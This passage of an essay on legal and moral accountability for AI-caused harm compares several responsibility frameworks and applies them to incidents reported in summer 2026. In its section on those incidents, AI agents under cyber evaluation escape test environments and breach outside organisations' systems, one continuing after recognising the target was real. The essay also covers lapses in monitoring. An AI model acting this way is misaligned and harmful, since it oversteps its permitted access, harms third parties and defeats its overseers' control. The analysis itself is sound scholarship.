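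Of these inferences, those drawn from safeguards are the strongest, because someone usually decided to include, omit or disable the safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a robotaxi, operated by the company Cruise, that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Its sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and carried out a routine manoeuvre to pull over, dragging the pedestrian trapped underneath. The car had no driver to blame, but the people who designed the manoeuvre could explain why it did not allow for someone under the car.

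The system's goals are weaker evidence of a person's intent. An AI agent may pursue something nobody asked for if a mistake in training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The agent's prediction is also weak evidence of what the manager foresaw if it was in a log he had no reason to open. A civil court might reasonably hold that he should have looked, but a criminal court that has to establish what he knew or intended would need evidence about him.

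Operational agency gives courts a useful list of things to look for. It can also help a careful defendant, since a developer could point to the safeguard that its customer disabled. Like the causal models that computer scientists propose, it depends on whom the court includes in the graph, so the patient's lawyers would have to make sure that the manager was in it.

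## Proposals that combine the two approaches

Operational agency already borrows from both approaches, since a court would study the AI system to judge the people behind it. Other, more general proposals address who should be held accountable when many people and companies contributed to a harm, as is usual when an AI agent is involved.

### A division of labour

One way to combine the approaches is to use principles to define people's duties and system properties as evidence of whether they met them. Institutions such as courts then decide the consequences. In the insurance case, the principle might be that an insurer must take reasonable care before it refuses treatment. The agent's error rate, the quota and the log of when the employee opened each file are evidence of how much care this insurer took.

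This arrangement is consistent with Lechterman's point that accountability cannot supply its own standard. But the jobs are hard to separate in practice. Engineers decide what to record long before any dispute, so they have to guess which principles will matter. If the insurer keeps no data on patients' ethnicity, a regulator will struggle to find out whether the agent refuses some ethnic groups more often than others.

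In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) recall a practical way to combine the two approaches that they and two colleagues proposed in 2021. A company would document how it makes decisions, audit itself, submit to an external audit and then seek accreditation from an outside body. By then, more than 100 sets of high-level principles existed, but the outside boards meant to hold companies to account had too little power to change anything inside them. Board members raised concerns in public instead, which alienated the companies further.

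### Faultless responsibility

A more radical proposal starts from harms that arise when many people each do something harmless. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ordinary ethics overlooks these harms because it concentrates on intentions. Suppose Alice means to cause one thing, Bob means to cause another, and the two together cause a harm. It does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the harm, so an ethics that judges only intentions finds nobody responsible. Floridi starts from whoever is affected and asks whether they are better or worse off. His mechanism has five steps:

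1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the outcome is acceptable.

The idea draws on the training of neural networks, in which a program sends information about an error back through the network to adjust its connections. It also draws on strict liability and the logical concept of common knowledge. A rule is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If people know in advance that all of them will be responsible for a harm, they may restrain one another and prevent it.

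Each contributor is fully responsible by default. Floridi illustrates this with Dutch traffic law, which lets two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. The court had decided differently in a 1931 case, in which a fourth boat moored alongside three others on a river where the limit was three. It held only the fourth boat responsible, because moving the others would have been much harder.

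The proposal takes from the human-centred approach the idea that individual agents bear responsibility and cannot pass it to the network as a whole. It takes from the system-based approach the aim of correcting what the network produces. Some AI systems may count as agents in the network, since Floridi uses much the same criteria for agency as he and Sanders did in 2004, but holding such a system responsible would again mean little more than correcting it.

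One objection is that the mechanism holds careful and careless people equally responsible. The employee who tried to read every file would be as responsible as the manager who set her quota. Floridi concedes that responsibility without fault is sometimes unfair, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he says, people at least know the rule in advance. But knowing the rule does not help an employee who cannot act on it, and he acknowledges in a footnote that a successful executive can more easily defy a boss than a junior employee can.

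The exceptions he allows are a better reply. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and a forum can adjust responsibility to how easily each agent could have avoided the harm. Anyone who behaved recklessly also remains responsible for doing so. The reasoning in the boats case would place most of the responsibility for the wrong denials on the manager.

These exceptions remove much of what was distinctive about holding everyone equally responsible. The comparison with neural networks supports the exceptions, because training adjusts each connection according to how much a change to it would reduce the error. The proposal is more convincing if equal responsibility is only a starting presumption. An outsider who cannot see who did what inside the insurer could then demand an answer from everyone involved, and each person would have to explain why they should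 not be held responsible.

Floridi also worries about excessive caution. Some cyclists might stop riding in pairs in case a stranger joined them, while reckless people might rely on everyone else's care. He suggests incentives and something like insurance to encourage reasonable risks. The mechanism can move a network towards a bad outcome as well as a good one. For example, an insurer could use it to hold its whole claims department responsible for every payment above a target.

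### Kinds of responsibility in a ship collision

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) think that many disputes about who is responsible go wrong because people mean different things by the word. They ask people to specify each part of the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be a decision, action, omission or consequence, such as a death. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish four kinds of responsibility.

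| Kind | When an actor bears it | Can an AI system bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome | Yes |
| Role | The actor had a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Tasks only |
| Legal liability | The law can punish the actor or make it pay compensation | No |
| Moral | The actor caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen it. Blame also requires falling short of a duty or standard of care | No |

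A role must also be fair to the person who holds it. Porter and colleagues say it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. The insurance employee's role is not achievable, even if her contract requires her to check every claim.

Their main example is an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it is heading for a crewed ship. The connection fails before the operator can change course, and the cargo ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the cameras, which nobody has maintained properly. The collision-avoidance software cannot identify the other ship in time. The ships collide, and several crew members die.

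Porter and colleagues begin with the causes, including the lost connection, the dirty cameras, the software's failure and the manufacturer's decision that the software was safe to install. They then ask who had a duty to prevent each one. They assume legal duties for the communications provider, the operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the camera maker and the software developer, but none for the software, which had only a task.

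Porter and colleagues then consider liability. The families' lawyers might prefer to sue over the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person or company could be extremely complicated. They suppose that a product claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds, and leave several other claims open. They also consider criminal charges, since the owner of a dangerously unsafe ship may have committed an offence under British law.

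Moral responsibility is distributed differently. The operator could not send a command without a connection, and so was not responsible for failing to send one. But if the operator could have raised an alarm to warn the other ship and did not, the operator may be responsible for that omission. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could probably have foreseen that neglecting them would make a collision more likely.

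Porter and colleagues combine a human-centred rule, that only people and institutions can bear duties and blame, with a detailed examination of the system in which the people involved worked. This is fairer than asking who was closest to the accident. They warn that that person can become a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone, because he or she is the easiest to sue.

However, the framework does not settle how much each contributor matters. It also only implies to whom an actor is responsible, so it can identify people who ought to answer, but the forum they answer to has to come from elsewhere. Because the example is invented, its facts are not in dispute. Real investigators would need the ship's records to establish whether the software would have recognised the other vessel through clean cameras.

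### Continuous accountability along the supply chain

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, complicate accountability further because one company's model often runs inside another company's product. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say that in 2021 it was reasonable to build accountability around the company developing an application. Today that company may depend on a model whose developer revises it without a published schedule. If a revision doubled the claims agent's error rate to one in ten overnight, the agent's developer and the insurer might both be unaware of it.

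Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose three changes. First, accountability should cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer through the application's developer to the user. Each would be accountable for its own contribution and would give the next party documentation and guarantees it could rely on by contract. Second, people should monitor outcomes continuously, because models that test well may behave unpredictably in use. Third, users should answer for deliberate misuse, though this would not excuse developers.

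Percy and d'Avila Garcez surround this chain with independent assessors, then market participants such as insurers and investors, then governments. Each group has less direct control and reacts more slowly than the one before. They take their standards from familiar principles such as transparency and fairness, and turn them into tests, contracts and certificates.

They illustrate it with a hypothetical government agency that buys a system to look for security threats in public messages. The agency gradually starts monitoring the whole population, and its analysts find ways to infer people's political views. An audit of one company could miss this because no single company sees all of it. With accountability along the chain, the company running the platform might notice the unusual pattern of use, and the firm that assembled the system might see that the agency had departed from its original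 purpose.

This would work only if those companies had a reason to report a paying customer. Percy and d’Avila Garcez recognise the problem and say that voluntary arrangements need aligned incentives, credible tests, shared information and an institution able to act on warnings. Without these, the arrangements could fragment or come under the control of dominant companies. They accept that some risks, including those to fundamental rights, may need formal regulation. Their example illustrates the proposal but is not evidence that it works.

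### The incidents of summer 2026

Two sets of incidents disclosed in summer 2026 are a hard test for all these proposals. In both, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems while developers were testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. No customer had asked for the attacks, and the developers had not intended the agents to reach real targets.

In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and an application on the cloud platform Modal. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed their role the next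 day. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access and communicate without authorisation, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI also had not been monitoring these evaluations. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

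OpenAI says the incident "should never have occurred". It paused some training, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and invited outside reviews. It is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a run. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

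The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

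The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July and notified Irregular and the organisations three days later. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it says one model continued its attack after recognising the target was real. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

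The European Commission is looking into both companies. Its AI Office asked them for information in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

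The Commission has also been investigating an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about it.

### Testing the proposals on the incidents

The proposals give different answers about who should account for the intrusions.

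| Proposal | Who answers? | To whom? | On what evidence? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | The company that owed the duty | A regulator or court | Logs, incident reports, replies to questions | A fine, an order or damages |
| Faultless responsibility | Every contributor, by default | Not specified | Proof of having contributed | Correction until the intrusions stop |
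| Kinds of responsibility | Different actors for different failures | Not specified | Each actor's duties, control and knowledge | Liability or blame, depending on the kind |
| Continuous accountability along the chain | Developers and users, each for their part | Assessors, business partners, governments | Continuous monitoring | Repairs, lost contracts, sometimes regulation |

The division of labour works well except when it comes to the institutions. Few would dispute the principle that a developer must contain a dangerous test. OpenAI's finding about its monitors is good evidence, and a regulator can use it to ask specifically who decided not to monitor these evaluations and why. Asking this also answers the objection that talking about systems hides the people who designed them.

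But the AI Act exempts research, and the intrusions happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the intrusions as failures of risk assessment, though some lawyers dispute that the Act covers them. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could lack the power to impose a fine even with excellent evidence.

A court is another possible forum. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The suit relies on a California rule that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

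The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, so the court may have to decide whether what one team saw in May counts as the company's knowledge. The ban also refers to harm suffered by the plaintiff, so OpenAI may argue that it doesn't apply because Hugging Face is not the plaintiff.

**Faultless responsibility** fits Anthropic's case well. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines had internet access, and the harm arose because what one company told the models did not match how the test environment was set up. If each company had expected to answer for the whole result, each would have had a reason to check the connection itself. Anthropic's promise to act as if it alone were responsible is close to what Floridi recommends, though a promise about repairs does not give the affected organisations a forum.

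The proposal fits OpenAI's case less well, because some people there had warning signs and others did not. If the team that noticed the problem in May were held as responsible as whoever chose not to monitor the tests, employees might pay less attention to problems. The network might even include Hugging Face, since stronger security there could have stopped the agents. Distinguishing among these contributors would depend mostly on Floridi's exceptions.

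The framework of Porter and colleagues starts by distinguishing each occurrence and who is responsible for it. Running the tests without monitoring, failing to escalate the warning and breaching Hugging Face are separate occurrences, and different people may be responsible for each. The leaders who handled the July security incident may not be morally responsible for missing the danger if they could not reasonably have known about it. OpenAI as an institution could still be responsible for having no reliable way to tell them.

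The framework requires roles to be clear, and in Anthropic's case they probably were not. Both companies could have checked whether the environment was sealed off, and neither did so adequately. Under the framework, none of the models would be to blame, not even the one that continued its attack. Their behaviour would still be evidence about how Anthropic trained them and what it told them. The framework would not compel either company to explain itself, because Porter and colleagues do not supply a forum.

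**Continuous accountability along the supply chain** identifies insufficient monitoring as the most practical failure. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. But Percy and d’Avila Garcez emphasise monitoring after a product's release, whereas these models caused harm during tests. Their proposal would need to cover a model from the moment it can act on other computers.

The proposal uses independent assessors to help keep developers honest. It would also need to hold those assessors to account, because their certificates are worth less if nobody examines their work. Irregular provided outside evaluations of this kind, and the environment in which it did so was part of what went wrong.

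### When each share is too small to matter

All these proposals involve many contributors, so responsibility may be spread too thinly to change anyone's behaviour. Floridi warns that "distributed" too often turns into "diffused", and he makes each contributor fully responsible partly to prevent this. The danger is greatest when a forum gives each contributor only a small share of the consequences.

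Suppose twenty companies contribute equally to an AI system that causes a $1 million loss, and any one of them could have prevented it with a $60,000 test. If each company pays only its own $50,000 share, none saves money by running the test alone. The victim also has to pursue twenty defendants, and loses $50,000 for each one that is bankrupt or impossible to find.

The long-established rule of joint and several liability addresses the victim's problem. The victim can collect the full $1 million from any liable company, though never more than $1 million in total. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others. If ten of them are bankrupt and it recovers $50,000 from each of the remaining nine, it bears $550,000 of the loss. The rule shifts the risk that someone cannot pay from the victim to a company that helped cause the harm.

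This reply is weaker as a way to prevent harm. If all twenty companies can pay, each still loses $50,000, which is less than the cost of the test. They would do better to split the cost of the test at $3,000 each, but someone has to arrange that. Joint and several liability gives them some reason to arrange it, because each company has to worry whether its partners are careful and solvent. A contract or a law could also make testing the duty of the company best placed to do it, much as the Dutch court singled out the fourth boat.

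The rule can also be harsh on a rich company that was barely at fault, since victims will usually sue whoever can pay. Some legislatures limit it for this reason. Pennsylvania's 60% threshold, which mattered in *Spencer v. Johnson*, generally protects defendants with a small share of the fault. But if twenty companies are each 5% at fault, none reaches the threshold, so the victim loses the rule's protection when responsibility is most widely spread. The European Union's new product liability directive has no such threshold for companies liable for the same damage.

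Joint and several liability applies only to liable parties, and it determines who pays without requiring anyone to explain what happened. But each contributor can still owe a full explanation. Even if Irregular fully explained to the affected organisations why its test environment had internet access, Anthropic would still owe them an explanation of why it had not checked.
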